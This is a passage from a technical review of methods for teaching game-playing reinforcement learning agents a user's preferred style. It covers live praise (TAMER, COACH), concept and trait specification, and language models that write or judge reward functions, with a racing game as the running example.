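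The program also tells the user which features it is unsure about and asks them to concentrate on those. When it learns from the answer, it assumes the user ignored everything else. In simulations with few questions, the better starting point improved results by up to 30.8% over standard question selection. In a user study, the starting point and the explanations each helped, and using both helped more. If a racing user's recordings never include a close fight, the program could ask them to compare two passes that differ mainly in how much room is left for the rival. The tests used robot arms, and the features came from a ready-made list, so the questions would still miss a style that isn't on the list.

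Another way to save answers is to start with a rough reward and let the user correct it. Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, write the reward as

r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a)

where r₀ is a first guess and r′ is a correction learned from comparisons. The guess can come from a designer, a language model or demonstrations, and it stays fixed while the correction changes. In one robot task, pressing a button, further training of a reward model learned from demonstrations got stuck at 20% success. Keeping that model fixed and learning a correction reached 100%. Most of the tests used simulated users and measured success at a task. In a game, r₀ could be the ordinary racing reward, which would leave the user's answers free to deal with style.

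A model can also compare the clips in the user's place. For example, Ma and colleagues had a vision-language model, which interprets both images and text, compare clips of racing agents against a written goal.

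## Praising the agent during play, and naming concepts and traits

A user who compares clips judges the agent after it has played, and the agent may need millions more steps before those judgments change how it plays. With live feedback, the user watches the agent learn and presses a button to praise or scold it, which can change its behaviour within minutes. Users who know what is wrong can also name it, such as a place the agent should avoid or a trait it should show less.

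### Predicting what the trainer will praise

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, introduced one of the best-known methods for live feedback, TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). The agent gets no reward from the game. It keeps a model, Ĥ(s, a), that predicts how much feedback the trainer would give for action a in state s, and it learns in a loop:

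1. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted feedback.
2. The trainer signals approval or disapproval, or does nothing.
3. If the trainer responded, the program adjusts the model to bring its prediction closer to the actual feedback.

Silence changes nothing, because the trainer may be distracted or may have left, satisfied with the result.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up rewards far into the future, but a TAMER agent considers only the feedback it expects for its next action. Knox and Stone reason that the trainer has already thought about the long-term consequences. Someone who scolds a Tetris agent for leaving a hole is thinking of the lines that the hole will block later. The agent therefore only has to learn to predict one person's reactions, without working out which early move caused a later failure. It also doesn't need to try actions at random, as long as the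 trainer knows that a better action exists. If the trainer keeps scolding one action, the feedback the agent predicts for it eventually falls below the prediction for another action, and the agent tries that one.

In the Tetris experiment, Knox and Stone gave trainers about 10 minutes to practise and about 15 minutes to train an agent. By the third game, the agents cleared about 66 lines per game. An agent trained with policy iteration, a conventional method, had cleared almost none by its third game but reached 3,183 lines after 1,500 games.

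The original TAMER used a simple linear model, which couldn't learn from screen images. Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced it with a neural network in *Deep TAMER*. To save the trainer's time, they first taught part of the network to compress images of the game, and stored each piece of feedback so the network could learn from it repeatedly. Nine people each trained an agent on Atari Bowling for 15 minutes, giving about 1,000 signals.

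On average, the agents passed their trainers' scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score after 15. Six of the nine ended up better than their trainers. Deep reinforcement learning agents of the time scored between 35 and 70 out of a possible 270, even after days of training. However, Warnell and colleagues tested only Bowling, which suits this method unusually well. Each throw involves only a few decisions, the result appears within seconds, and judging a throw is easier than making a good one.

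### Delayed feedback

People usually take 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, according to *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017). A game may run through many steps in that time, so the program has to guess which actions the feedback refers to.

Deep TAMER applied each feedback signal equally to everything the agent had done between 4 and 0.2 seconds earlier. Bowling ran at about 20 steps a second, so one signal labelled about 76 actions. Warnell and colleagues also tried a rule from earlier TAMER research that put most of the weight on the last second or so, and the agents did worse. The trainers waited to see how many pins fell, so their feedback usually came two to four seconds after the throw or spin it was meant for.

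A window that wide would be a problem in a racing game. Within four seconds, a driver can brake late, brush a rival and take the next corner perfectly, and one signal of disapproval would count against all three actions. A developer can partly solve this by slowing the game down. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, ran Minecraft at a fifth of its normal speed to give trainers time to react.

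### Praise depends on what the agent did before

TAMER treats feedback as a fixed judgement of an action, but Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing a forbidden patch. In the first two rounds, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the participant's group. In the third round, every dog took the same passable route.

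The researchers compared the average feedback for the first step of that route, on a scale from −50 to 50. Participants whose dog had been bad saw the step as an improvement and gave it +9.8, while those whose dog had been passable gave −18.3 and those whose dog had been good gave −10.8.

Their method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), therefore treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's current play:

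A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and then playing as usual, and V(s) is the expected return from playing as usual.

Suppose that, in a racing game, ramming the rival leads to a return of 0, staying behind to 4 and passing cleanly to 10. While the agent nearly always rams, V is about 0, so staying behind has an advantage of +4. Once the agent nearly always passes cleanly, V is about 10, so staying behind has an advantage of −6 and passing cleanly has an advantage of about 0. A trainer might therefore praise the agent for staying behind at first, scold it for the same thing later, and stop commenting on clean passes once they are routine. This feedback is consistent under COACH's assumptions but not under TAMER's.

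COACH has no model of the trainer. It changes the policy directly:

θ ← θ + α · f · ∇ log π(a|s)

Here θ stands for the numbers that define the policy π, f is the feedback, and α sets the size of the change. The last term is the direction of change in θ that makes action a more likely in state s. Praise makes the action more likely, criticism makes it less likely, and no feedback leaves the policy unchanged.

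MacGlashan and colleagues saw this difference when they trained a small wheeled robot. Using many rapid signals of praise, they taught a TAMER robot to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer praised it once for this, and it started to move. TAMER's estimate of the praise for staying still was already high, so a single signal lowered it, and moving forward became the action with the highest predicted feedback. Under COACH, any praise for staying still makes the robot more likely to do it again.

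A trainer may also want to praise a whole sequence of actions. COACH keeps a running record of the agent's actions, called an eligibility trace, in which older actions count for less. With the robot's settings, an action lost half its weight after about half a second under the ordinary praise button and after nearly four minutes under a stronger one. The trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then pressed the stronger button. Afterwards, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

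COACH learned all five behaviours the researchers tried, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. One of the researchers did the training, so this is weak evidence about ordinary users.

Arumugam and colleagues extended COACH to neural networks and tested it in a Minecraft room, where the agent had to walk to a gold block or patrol the edge of the room clockwise. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 feedback signals. In the gold-block task, most of the early signals were criticism. In the patrol task, the trainers gave almost no feedback once the agent was patrolling correctly.

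The researchers kept the policy nearly undecided between actions, so that a few signals would change what the agent did. They reasoned that trainers who saw no effect would become frustrated and give up. The patrolling agent sometimes cut across the middle of the room, though it nearly always recovered. Here too, the trainers were two of the researchers.

COACH also has a theoretical weakness. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that it can behave sub-optimally under each of the three kinds of feedback they analysed, including the advantage feedback it was designed for. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges in all three cases.

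Shifting standards may also help explain the inconsistent live scores that *Pref-GUIDE* reports. Such shifts affect comparisons less, because the user judges both clips by the standard they hold at the time.

### Collecting praise without finishing

Trainers tend to give more praise than criticism, which is a problem if the agent adds up future praise the way an ordinary agent adds up reward. Knox and Stone called this the "positive circuits" problem in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*.

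In the trophy game, suppose the trainer gives +1 for every step towards the trophy and nothing for a step away. When the character is one step from the trophy, finishing earns a last +1 and ends the game. The agent can instead step back, step forward again for +1, and repeat this for ever. With γ = 0.9, the return for pacing back and forth is

0 + 0.9 + 0 + 0.9³ + 0 + 0.9⁵ + … = 4.74

The agent therefore never takes the trophy. Pacing has a higher return than finishing whenever γ is above about 0.62. If the trainer also gave −1 for each step back, finishing would always be better, but that depends on the trainer penalizing every mistake.

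Setting γ to 0, as TAMER does, removes the incentive to pace. Knox and Stone (2014) found in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* that all earlier systems of this kind had discounted future feedback more heavily than is usual in reinforcement learning. But a short-sighted agent depends on the trainer's reactions for every decision. If a door on its usual route closes, it can't plan a way round by itself.

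They instead treated the game as continuing after the agent reaches its goal. In the example, the character would return to the start, and later praise would still count. An agent that kept walking to the trophy would then earn +1 on every step, for a return of 10, and pacing would no longer be worthwhile. With this change, agents in several user studies learned successfully while taking future praise into account.

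That success required the program to update its estimates for every state equally. When it updated mainly the states close to the agent, the excess of praise caused problems even in continuing games. A commercial game has far too many states to update them all, so excess praise would probably cause problems there too.

Trainers may also press the button for reasons other than judging the agent's actions. *Learning User Preferences via Reinforcement Learning with Spatial Interface Valuing* (Alonso, 2019) summarises an earlier experiment in which people taught a simulated robot. They used reward to comment on what it had done, but also to encourage it and to guide what it did next. A program that applies every signal to past actions will misinterpret such guidance.

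Live feedback takes less effort than comparing clips when the user can judge each action quickly and wants to see the effect immediately. The Minecraft agents needed fewer than 100 signals, while the Atari agents of Christiano and colleagues needed thousands of comparisons and millions of steps, though for much harder games. But live feedback requires the user to pay attention continuously and keep up with the game, whereas they can compare clips whenever they like.

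Soni, Thakur and colleagues (2022) point out in *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* that users of TAMER have to give feedback on the whole task, even if their style preference concerns only one part of it. Someone who only wants the agent to stay out of one room would first have to teach it everything else.

### Naming something to avoid

Soni and colleagues built PRESCA (Preference Specification through Concept Acquisition) for users who can name what they want the agent to avoid. Their test game is a simple two-dimensional version of Minecraft on a seven-by-seven grid. The agent must place a ladder at a target. It can collect planks and make a ladder at a crafting station, or it can enter a storage area, pick up a broken ladder and repair it at the station. The user wants the agent to stay out of the storage area.

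The system has a vocabulary of concepts, each of which is either true or false in any state. It can already recognise "has a broken ladder" but not "in the storage area". Asking the user which random images show the agent there would waste most of the questions. If the agent were in the storage area in one image out of 20, the user would have to label about 2,000 images to find 100 positive examples.

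PRESCA uses a causal link to find examples faster. The agent can pick up a broken ladder only in the storage area, so it must have been there just before it got one. The procedure is as follows:

1. The user names the new concept and states the link, here that being in the storage area comes before having a broken ladder.
2. The agent moves at random until "has a broken ladder" changes from false to true. The program saves the state just before the change as an example of the new concept.
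3. From these examples, the agent takes short random walks, which usually stay in the area. The user labels the resulting images, and the program collects 100 positive examples.
4. The user labels images from random play, most of which show the agent somewhere else, until the program has 200 negative examples.
5. A neural network learns to tell from an image whether the agent is in the storage area.
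6. The agent trains on the game's reward, with a penalty of 2 for every state that the network places in the storage area.
7. The concept joins the vocabulary, so the next user can ask for it without labelling anything.

The link can also be less direct and less certain. If the system recognises only "has a ladder", it first has to learn about broken ladders, and the agent might have used planks instead. In these cases, the user also draws boxes around the relevant part of a few images. The program then looks for similar patches in other images and labels the images that contain them.

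| Concept the system already knew | Labels from the user | Boxes drawn |
|---|---|---|
| Has a broken ladder | 303 | 0 |
| Has a ladder | 381 | 15 |
| Ladder at the target | 382 | 30 |

Without the boxes, the two longer chains took 527 and 689 labels. The procedure requires 300 examples, so with a count of 303, almost no questions were wasted.

In every case, the PRESCA agent completed all ten maps and never entered the storage area. An ordinary agent also completed every map but violated the preference in all of them. This contrast is less impressive because Soni and colleagues gave both agents a bonus of 2 for picking up a broken ladder, to make sure that the best policy without PRESCA would violate the preference. The experiment still shows that the learned penalty can overcome a strong incentive. But a simulated user answered every question correctly, whereas real people would make some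 mistakes.

The experiment also didn't compare PRESCA with learning from comparisons of clips. Soni and colleagues argue that comparisons would take much more feedback, but in Microsoft Research's wall task, 50 were enough to teach a preference about movement. The two tasks are too different to compare these numbers directly, and labelling one image is quicker than watching two clips. Still, 303 labels is a lot to ask of one user for one preference. PRESCA more clearly reduces the feedback needed from later users, who can reuse the concept. A vision-language model, like the one Ma and colleagues used to compare racing clips, could now probably supply many of the labels.

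In many games, the designer wouldn't need PRESCA to detect when the character is in a storage area. The game already stores the character's coordinates, so a simple test of them would do. The method is more useful when the agent sees only the screen or when the game doesn't store the concept as a quantity. It also requires the user's wish to have a recognisable place in a sequence of events, as having a key does before opening a door. "Racing fairly" isn't a precondition for anything the system could detect.

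PRESCA assumes that the penalty is large enough for the best policy to avoid the concept altogether, which suits an absolute ban. If the user would accept an occasional shortcut through the storage area, someone has to choose the penalty's size, which raises the same difficulties as writing a reward by hand. Soni and colleagues also describe, but didn't test, a way to request a visit to a place instead of banning it. The agent would earn a bonus only on its first visit, so that it couldn't collect the bonus repeatedly.

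### Asking for more or less of a trait

*Relative Behavioral Attributes* (Guan, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2022) lets users adjust traits that come in degrees, such as the softness of a walking robot's movement or the length of its steps. A user can ask the robot to move "a bit more softly", which a true-or-false concept can't express. The developer teaches the system the traits once. Each user then watches the agent and asks for more or less of a trait until satisfied.

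The simpler of their two methods starts with recordings that the developer has ranked by each trait, for instance from the softest walk to the heaviest. A neural network learns to score how strongly a clip shows each trait, using the Bradley-Terry formula with "shows more of this trait" in place of "preferred". A reward model then learns to reward behaviour whose scores are close to any chosen target. This stage needs no further human labels, because the program can calculate from the scores which of two clips is closer to the target.

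The user never sees these scores. The program starts in the middle of the range and halves the range after each answer. If softness runs from 0 to 10 and the user wants about 3, the program first shows a walk at 5. The user asks for less, so the next walk is at 2.5. The user then asks for more and sees 3.75, then asks for less and sees 3.125. Four answers narrow the range to a sixteenth. Comparing two clips, by contrast, doesn't reveal which trait the user cared about.

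Guan and colleagues tested the methods on nine traits across four tasks: walking, lifting an object with a robot arm, changing lanes in a car and moving like a snake. For each task, they picked 20 target behaviours, and a simulated user gave feedback until the agent came close enough to the target or the number of feedback requests reached 500. The next table compares the simpler method with learning from pairwise comparisons. The averages cover only successful attempts.

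| Task | Success with traits | Rounds of feedback | Success with comparisons | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change | 95% | 4.0 | 100% | 162 |
| Robot arm | 100% | 2.8 | 60% | 160 |
| Snake | 85% | 4.2 | 5% | not reported |
| Walker | 100% | 3.8 | 100% | 85 |

The trait method needed less than a twentieth as many answers as the comparison method wherever the researchers reported both figures. They had helped the comparison method by letting it pick from existing behaviours instead of training an agent after each answer. When they required a closer match to the target, the trait method's success rate fell to between 55% and 80%, and the comparison method's fell to 35% or less.

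These counts don't include the developer's work. Learning two traits took around 200 ordered clips. In the experiment, the program could order them using measurements such as the speed at which the robot's feet hit the ground. A person sorting 200 clips by comparing pairs would need more than 1,200 comparisons for each trait. Rough ratings might be good enough, but the method saves effort overall only if many users use the same traits, which is reasonable to expect for a published game.

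The other method learns small edits. It takes the current clip and a request such as "softer", and rewards behaviour that is noticeably softer but otherwise about the same. This makes it easier to add traits, because the program doesn't need a complete set of target scores. However, this method was less reliable in most tests. The developer also has to find pairs of clips that differ slightly in one trait, and must judge how large a change has to be to be noticeable.

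Both methods had more trouble near the extremes. In one case, the user asked for longer steps and the program raised the target, but the robot's steps stayed the same, so the search got stuck. The scores were still accurate there, but the reward model was weak. It has to learn a different ordering of behaviours for every possible target. If a player of a racing game wants an exceptionally gentle driver, the agent might stop responding to requests before it is gentle enough.

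### When the user cannot name the wish

PRESCA and trait adjustment don't help a user who feels that the agent's play looks wrong but can't say why. PRESCA has no concept to learn, and the existing traits may not include the one that matters. For example, a user bothered by late braking might keep asking for less speed, and the agent would get slower but still brake late.

Guan and colleagues tried using a program to discover traits in unlabelled recordings. It grouped clips that looked similar but had difficulty capturing subtle differences and didn't arrange the clips in any meaningful order. They concluded that people have to label the traits. Live feedback and comparisons still work for traits that have no name.

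Shi, Zhu and colleagues, in *Interactive Reward Tuning*, offer another way to search by eye. Their system shows a map of many possible behaviours at once, each produced by a different set of reward weights:

1. The developer trains one agent to follow any combination of weights.
2. The program samples many combinations and records how the agent behaves under each.
3. It places the recordings on a two-dimensional map, with similar movements close together.
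4. The user selects a group of points and sees sample videos, the weights behind them and charts of the agent's movement.
5. The user narrows the search to promising areas, and the program can generate new behaviours there.
6. Once the user has settled on a set of weights, the developer trains the agent further on that reward.

The researchers demonstrate this with a simulated two-legged robot that has to do the splits. The reward has four terms: the angle between the thighs, closeness to the ground, straight legs and a straight torso. The map showed two clusters, and in the larger one the robot kept its body straight and fell over, because the reward gave straightness too much weight. The robots in the other cluster attempted the splits, but some toppled over at the end and others bent their legs. The user filtered out both faults by setting conditions on the torso's height and the leg angles,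 without watching every video.

Users can start this search without naming what they want, and they can discard a whole cluster of bad behaviours after seeing a few samples. Pairwise comparison would keep showing them individual clips, including many from regions they have already ruled out.

The measured advantage is small, however. Shi and colleagues simulated searches for one target among 200 candidates and scored each search by how close it came to the target, with 1 as a perfect match. After 15 questions on average, their method reached 0.954 with one kind of simulated user and 0.972 with another, compared with 0.929 and 0.904 for pairwise comparison.

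The candidates were random points on a plane, not recordings of trained agents, and the score depended only on the distance between points. This built in the assumption that a user would like behaviours close together on the map about equally. On a real map, a clean pass might be right next to one with a slight brush, and a user might not like both equally.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their system requires some skill in reading charts, and that teaching a beginner could take longer than answering ordinary comparisons. The system also handles only rewards that are weighted sums of terms a developer has already written, so features can be missing, as with hand-written rewards.

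## Describing the behaviour in words and letting a language model write the reward

A user can often describe the play they want in a sentence, such as "race hard but cleanly, and take more risk on the last lap". An engineer used to have to turn that sentence into a reward function. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and code, can now write the function, even with features that no developer has prepared.

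### From a sentence to a reward function

Most systems of this kind run roughly the same loop:

1. The user describes the behaviour. A developer has already supplied either the game's code or a list of the quantities it can report.
2. The language model writes one or more reward functions as code. The system runs the code, and if it fails, the language model gets the error message and tries again.
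3. An agent trains on each reward function.
4. If there are several agents, a judge picks the best. The judge can be a success score, a person or another model.
5. The user watches the chosen agent and comments on it in words.
6. The language model revises the code, using the comment, the old code and often a record of how much each part of the reward earned during training. The loop then returns to step 3.

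In the invented racing game, the language model might at first subtract 4 for contact on ordinary laps and 2 on the last. The agent would then accept a risk of contact of up to 25% (1/4) on ordinary laps and 50% (1/2) on the last, but the user wants at most 10% and 40%. The user sees too much bumping and writes "still too rough, especially early on". The language model might then raise the penalties to 10 and 2.5, which match the user's limits, or to 20 and 3, which make the agent too timid. The user has to watch again because the comment doesn't specify how much to raise the penalties.

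The user no longer has to choose features, write code or set weights, but still has to describe the behaviour, judge whether the agent shows it, and explain what is wrong if it doesn't. Someone also has to pay for the training. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive NPC Behavior in Multi-Agent Combat Games* (2026) points out that the finished agent cannot respond to a specific opponent during play, because the language model works only during training.

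Two systems from 2023 established the approach on simulated robots, both using OpenAI's GPT-4. *Text2Reward* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 write one reward function at a time. On 13 of 17 object-handling tasks, the resulting agents did about as well as agents trained on expert-written rewards, or better. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-4 write 16 reward functions per round and improve on the best one. The resulting rewards beat expert-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks.

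However, Eureka picked the best reward using a success score that came with each task. A user who could write such a score for "clean racing" would already have solved much of the problem. The researchers also taught a simulated humanoid to run using a person's written comments in place of the automatic feedback. This agent ran a bit slower but more steadily, and a large majority of 20 people preferred it to the one Eureka had produced from the score.

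### Good sportsmanship in Gran Turismo 7

Ma and colleagues, whose Gran Turismo agent was compared with GT Sophy, wanted a system that needed no success score. (Their lead author is a different Ma from Eureka's.) They chose a deliberately vague instruction: "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". The language model, GPT-4o, got a list of variables with comments instead of the game's code, and had to rely on its own knowledge of physics and racing for the rest.

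Each round went as follows:

1. GPT-4o wrote ten reward functions. It described the parts of each in plain English first, then wrote the code and set the weights.
2. A filter kept the five with the highest TAC, the measure of how well a reward function agrees with earlier judgements.
3. An agent trained on each of the five for a fifth of the length of a full GT Sophy run. From the second round on, training also used recorded experience from the previous round's best agent, which sped up learning.
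4. GPT-4.1, a model that can interpret images, compared every pair of agents. A Bradley-Terry model turned the ten choices into a ranking.
5. One of the researchers watched the top agent and wrote a comment.

A race could last half an hour, so the comparisons in step 4 used at most the first three minutes. The system cut these into 15-second clips and added the game's data for each frame. GPT-4.1 described the two agents side by side, clip by clip. A language model then read all the descriptions and had to choose the better agent, without the option of a tie.

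After four rounds, the researchers used the final reward to train new agents for ten days, the length of a full GT Sophy run. They ran the whole procedure ten times, and two variations ten times each. One variation replaced the human comments with a language model's description of the top agent's driving. The other followed Text2Reward, with a single reward function per round and a human comment but no filter or ranking.

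Each agent started last in four-lap races against 19 of the game's built-in drivers. The researchers checked for sportsmanship by setting limits on the time an agent could spend in contact with other cars and off the track. They trained five GT Sophy agents and used the worst of their results as the limits. An agent that exceeded either limit counted as finishing last.

| Ten runs of each | Several rewards, human comments | Several rewards, no human | One reward, human comments |
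|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed within the limits | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| Finished higher than GT Sophy on average | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Best agent's average distance from the leader | 243 m | 320 m | 269 m |

GT Sophy averaged 318 metres from the leader, compared with 549 metres for a human expert who regularly ranks in the top 5% of players.

Human comments seem to have mattered most for keeping to the rules. With them, 18 of 20 runs stayed within the limits, compared with 3 of 10 without. Among the runs without a person, performance also tended to diverge from round to round. The benefit of writing several rewards is less certain, since differences of 10 to 8 and 3 to 1 could easily be due to chance.

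Experts had refined GT Sophy's reward over a long time, so beating it in three runs out of ten with one sentence and a few comments is a strong result. The limits also favoured GT Sophy, whose agents could never exceed them. But the person commenting was a researcher who knew both the game and reinforcement learning. A player who could write only "it feels unfair" might benefit less from the loop.

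Ma and colleagues also tried two instructions that nobody had attempted with reinforcement learning in this game. One asked the agent to race in reverse as fast as possible, and the other to drift as much as possible, both while otherwise obeying the rules. They ran each once, and people who watched judged that the agents did what was asked. They couldn't say how close either agent was to the best possible, and one run of each isn't enough to tell how often the method would succeed. Still, both were clear requests about how to drive, and the user needed no existing reward for either.

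### How far to trust the automatic judge

The system depends on GPT-4.1 choosing the agents a person would choose. To test this, Ma and colleagues asked ten people who knew the game to each compare 20 to 30 pairs of agents, using the same instruction.

| Whose choices | Agreement |
|---|---|
| People with each other | 78.5% |
| GPT-4.1 with people, using video and game data | 74.1% |
| GPT-4.1 with people, using game data alone | 71.5% |
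| GPT-4.1 with people, using video alone | 63.0% |

Guessing would give 50%. Given both the video and the game's data, GPT-4.1 agreed with people nearly as often as they agreed with each other, but it relied mainly on the data, and the people had only the video. This is a concern for style because a player may care about something that is visible on screen but missing from the data, and the judge's accuracy may then be closer to 63%. Newer models probably interpret video better than GPT-4.1, which dates from early 2025, though *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* found that even people judge some behaviour poorly from video. In the first row, people disagreed on about one pair in five, so a judge that matched the average person would still be wrong for some users.

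The TAC filter, which was meant to discard bad rewards before an agent was trained on them, was less successful. Ma and colleagues pooled the 400 choices that GPT-4.1 had made over the ten runs, calculated TAC from samples of different sizes, and checked whether the reward with the higher TAC had produced the agent that GPT-4.1 preferred. TAC predicted the preferred agent clearly better than guessing only when it was calculated from about 100 choices or more.

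Each run collected ten choices per round, so the filter had none to use in the first round and only 30 in the fourth. The researchers concluded that it had probably contributed little. Training 15 agents in one round would give 105 pairs to compare, but would take three times as much training. A studio could avoid that extra training by starting with judgements saved from earlier projects, as long as they reflected the same idea of good racing.

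The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CARD, a system that tries to save training time by using recorded trajectories to refine the reward code, without training a new agent after every revision.

### Good features, uncertain weights

The language model was better at choosing features than at weighting them. All 200 reward functions that Ma and colleagues analysed rewarded progress and penalised collisions and leaving the track. Of these, 91% also penalised jerky driving, and 59% rewarded clean overtaking. The researchers then adjusted only the weights to bring each function as close as possible to one whose agent had beaten GT Sophy. On recorded driving, the adjusted functions gave almost perfectly correlated rewards, so the original functions had differed mainly in their weights.

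Even then, the adjusted weights didn't always produce an equally good driver. When the researchers retrained agents on two of the weaker reward functions, one of the new agents finished higher but also hit more cars. The Lunar Lander rewards with equal TAC scores had the same problem.

Afonso, Leite and colleagues (2025), in *Self-correcting Reward Shaping via Language Models for Reinforcement Learning Agents in Games*, gave the language model only the weights to set. Their team, from Electronic Arts and the KTH Royal Institute of Technology, wanted studios to be able to retune an agent automatically whenever a game changes. The test was a simple racing game in which the agent had to drive laps as fast as possible without leaving the track. The reward was a weighted sum of four terms that a developer had written:

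- a reward for speed and acceleration
- a penalty for leaving the road
- a reward for driving at a chosen distance from the centre of the road
- a reward for pointing along the track

OpenAI's o3 model proposed the four weights, and an agent trained with them. The system then reported how often the agent completed a lap, left the road or ran out of time, and its average speed. o3 used these figures and the earlier weights to propose new weights, without ever seeing the agent drive. A human expert did the same job with the same written information.

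| Successful laps | Language model | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 12.4% | 0% |
| After 1 revision | 73.6% | 13.6% |
| After 2 revisions | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| After 3 revisions | 72.4% | 86.8% |
| After 4 revisions | 76.8% | 93.6% |
| After 5 revisions | 80.4% | 26.0% |

The language model produced a usable driver sooner, but the expert's best driver was better. The two drivers were almost equally fast, taking 855 and 850 steps per successful lap. The expert's results collapsed at the end because doubling the off-road penalty from 50 to 100 left the agent running out of time in 52% of attempts. In practice, anyone would go back to the weights from the fourth revision, so it is fairer to compare the expert's 93.6% with the language model's 80.4%. This comparison is still rough because there was only one expert and one sequence of revisions on each side.

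Besides the user's one-sentence goal, the language model received expert instructions on what each reward term did and how to adjust it. For example, the instructions included the fact that a weight of −0.5 on road position would make the car drive in the middle of the left lane. A developer has to write this guidance for every new game.

Feedback is the greater limitation for style. Afonso and colleagues acknowledge that users have to decide which statistics the system reports, and that numbers may miss subtle behaviour. A driver who lurches round the track could have the same success rate and average speed as a smooth one, and nothing in the feedback would prompt the language model to change the reward. The researchers suggest that a designer could also ask the agent to drive cautiously or keep to one side of the road, but they tested only fast laps.

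### Picking the best and worst agent

A user may dislike how an agent moves but be unable to explain why. *ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) lets the user choose between videos instead of writing comments. The method, in-context preference learning, adds these choices to the language model's prompt, without retraining the language model or training a separate reward model.

In each round, the language model writes six reward functions and an agent trains on each. The user watches six videos of the agents and picks the best and the worst. The language model then receives the code for both reward functions, along with figures showing how each part of the reward changed during training. It also receives a summary of what changed between the winners of earlier rounds. It uses this information to write six new functions.

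Finding the best of six videos takes five comparisons, and finding the worst of the other five takes four. Five rounds take 45 comparisons, and choosing the best of the five winners takes four more, for a total of 49. Each answer can have a larger effect than in ordinary learning from comparisons, because the language model can rewrite part of the formula in response.

With a simulated user, the method did better on seven harder robot tasks than three conventional methods that used 15,000 comparisons each. But much of this advantage came from the language model's prior knowledge and its access to the simulator's code. On a task with a four-legged robot, the best conventional method scored 8.5. The language model scored 12.0 with the simulated user's choices, and 9.4 when it wrote the same number of reward functions without feedback. When volunteers made the choices, the researchers reported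 an improvement over no feedback in three of five tasks.

The test most relevant to style was to make a simulated humanoid jump "like a real human". Without guidance, the agents usually lifted one leg and pushed off with the other. This got them off the ground, so it would have been good enough if jumps were scored on height. In the first round, the volunteer rejected a jump like this in favour of an agent that tried to use both legs but didn't leave the ground. By the fifth and sixth rounds, the humanoid was bending both legs and lowering its upper body before jumping. Of 20 other people, 17 preferred this jump to the best one produced without feedback.

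The volunteer had recognised that a failed attempt was promising, a judgement that is hard to express as a score and would have been awkward to put into words. However, the evidence comes from one pair of videos, and the task was a single movement in a robot simulator. Players would also have to be patient, since each round involved a wait of several hours. Yu and colleagues suggest also letting people explain their choices, which would combine this method with written comments.

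### Helping users work out what they mean

Users may not have a settled preference when they start. Blair, Larson and Law (2024), in *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, built a dialogue that helps people form one. In their first study, 21 people taught the system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour in a game where four agents each own an orchard on a six-by-six grid. The participant judges one agent, which can pick apples and collect rubbish anywhere on the grid.

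1. The program sorts more than 1,000 recordings into groups of similar ones and shows the user one from each group.
2. The user explains in one to three sentences whether the agent is being respectful.
3. A language model guesses what the user is basing the answers on, such as whether the agent stays in its own orchard. It also suggests other things to consider, such as whether the agent helps to pick up rubbish.
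4. The user responds to the guess and the suggestions. If their view has changed, they can explain the first recordings again.
5. The language model judges new recordings in the light of the conversation, and the user explains the one it is least certain about.

The program measures uncertainty from the probabilities that the language model gives to the two possible answers:

U = 1 − |p(respectful) − p(disrespectful)|

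If the probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, U is 0.9, and the recording is worth asking the user about. If they are 0.99 and 0.01, U is 0.02, and their answer would probably add little.

The language model acts as the reward model in this process, rather than writing reward code. It receives the conversation and a text version of a trajectory, and outputs 1 for respectful or 0 for disrespectful. Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) had introduced this use of a language model in *Reward Design with Language Models*, partly to train negotiating agents in styles such as "versatile". They found that a user's explanation can replace many examples. In a game about accepting or rejecting offers of money, one example with an explanation was enough for accurate judgements, and accuracy fell by about 32% on average without the explanation.

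The dialogue in the apple game took 16 minutes on average. Participants then labelled 50 recordings, and the researchers used 20 of them to test the language model. Its labels matched the user's 68% of the time, compared with 59% for a version that had the user's explanations but not the exchange about reasons. These figures give equal weight to respectful and disrespectful recordings, so guessing would score 50%. In a second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do in unavoidable accidents, and the dialogue raised accuracy from 53% to 65%.

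Ordinary labels sometimes worked better than the dialogue. A small neural network trained on 30 labels from each person reached 59% in the apple game but 79% in the driving study, where the dialogue reached 65%. The network there received 26 numbers that already described features of each dilemma, such as who was in danger. The dialogue therefore seems most useful when nobody has yet listed what matters to the user.

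Participants meant different things by "respectful". The researchers counted 12 features that participants used to judge it. One person used a single feature, three used seven, and only one pair used the same set. A network trained on everyone's combined labels did no better than guessing. A studio that trained one "respectful" companion for all its players would probably disappoint many of them.

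Some of the features also depended on the order of events. Some participants thought it acceptable to enter a neighbour's orchard if the neighbour had intruded first, and others wanted the agent to clear rubbish before taking apples. The reward functions in the Gran Turismo experiment received only the current and previous moments of the race, so they couldn't have expressed a rule such as "only block a driver who blocked you earlier" unless the game kept a record of who had blocked whom.

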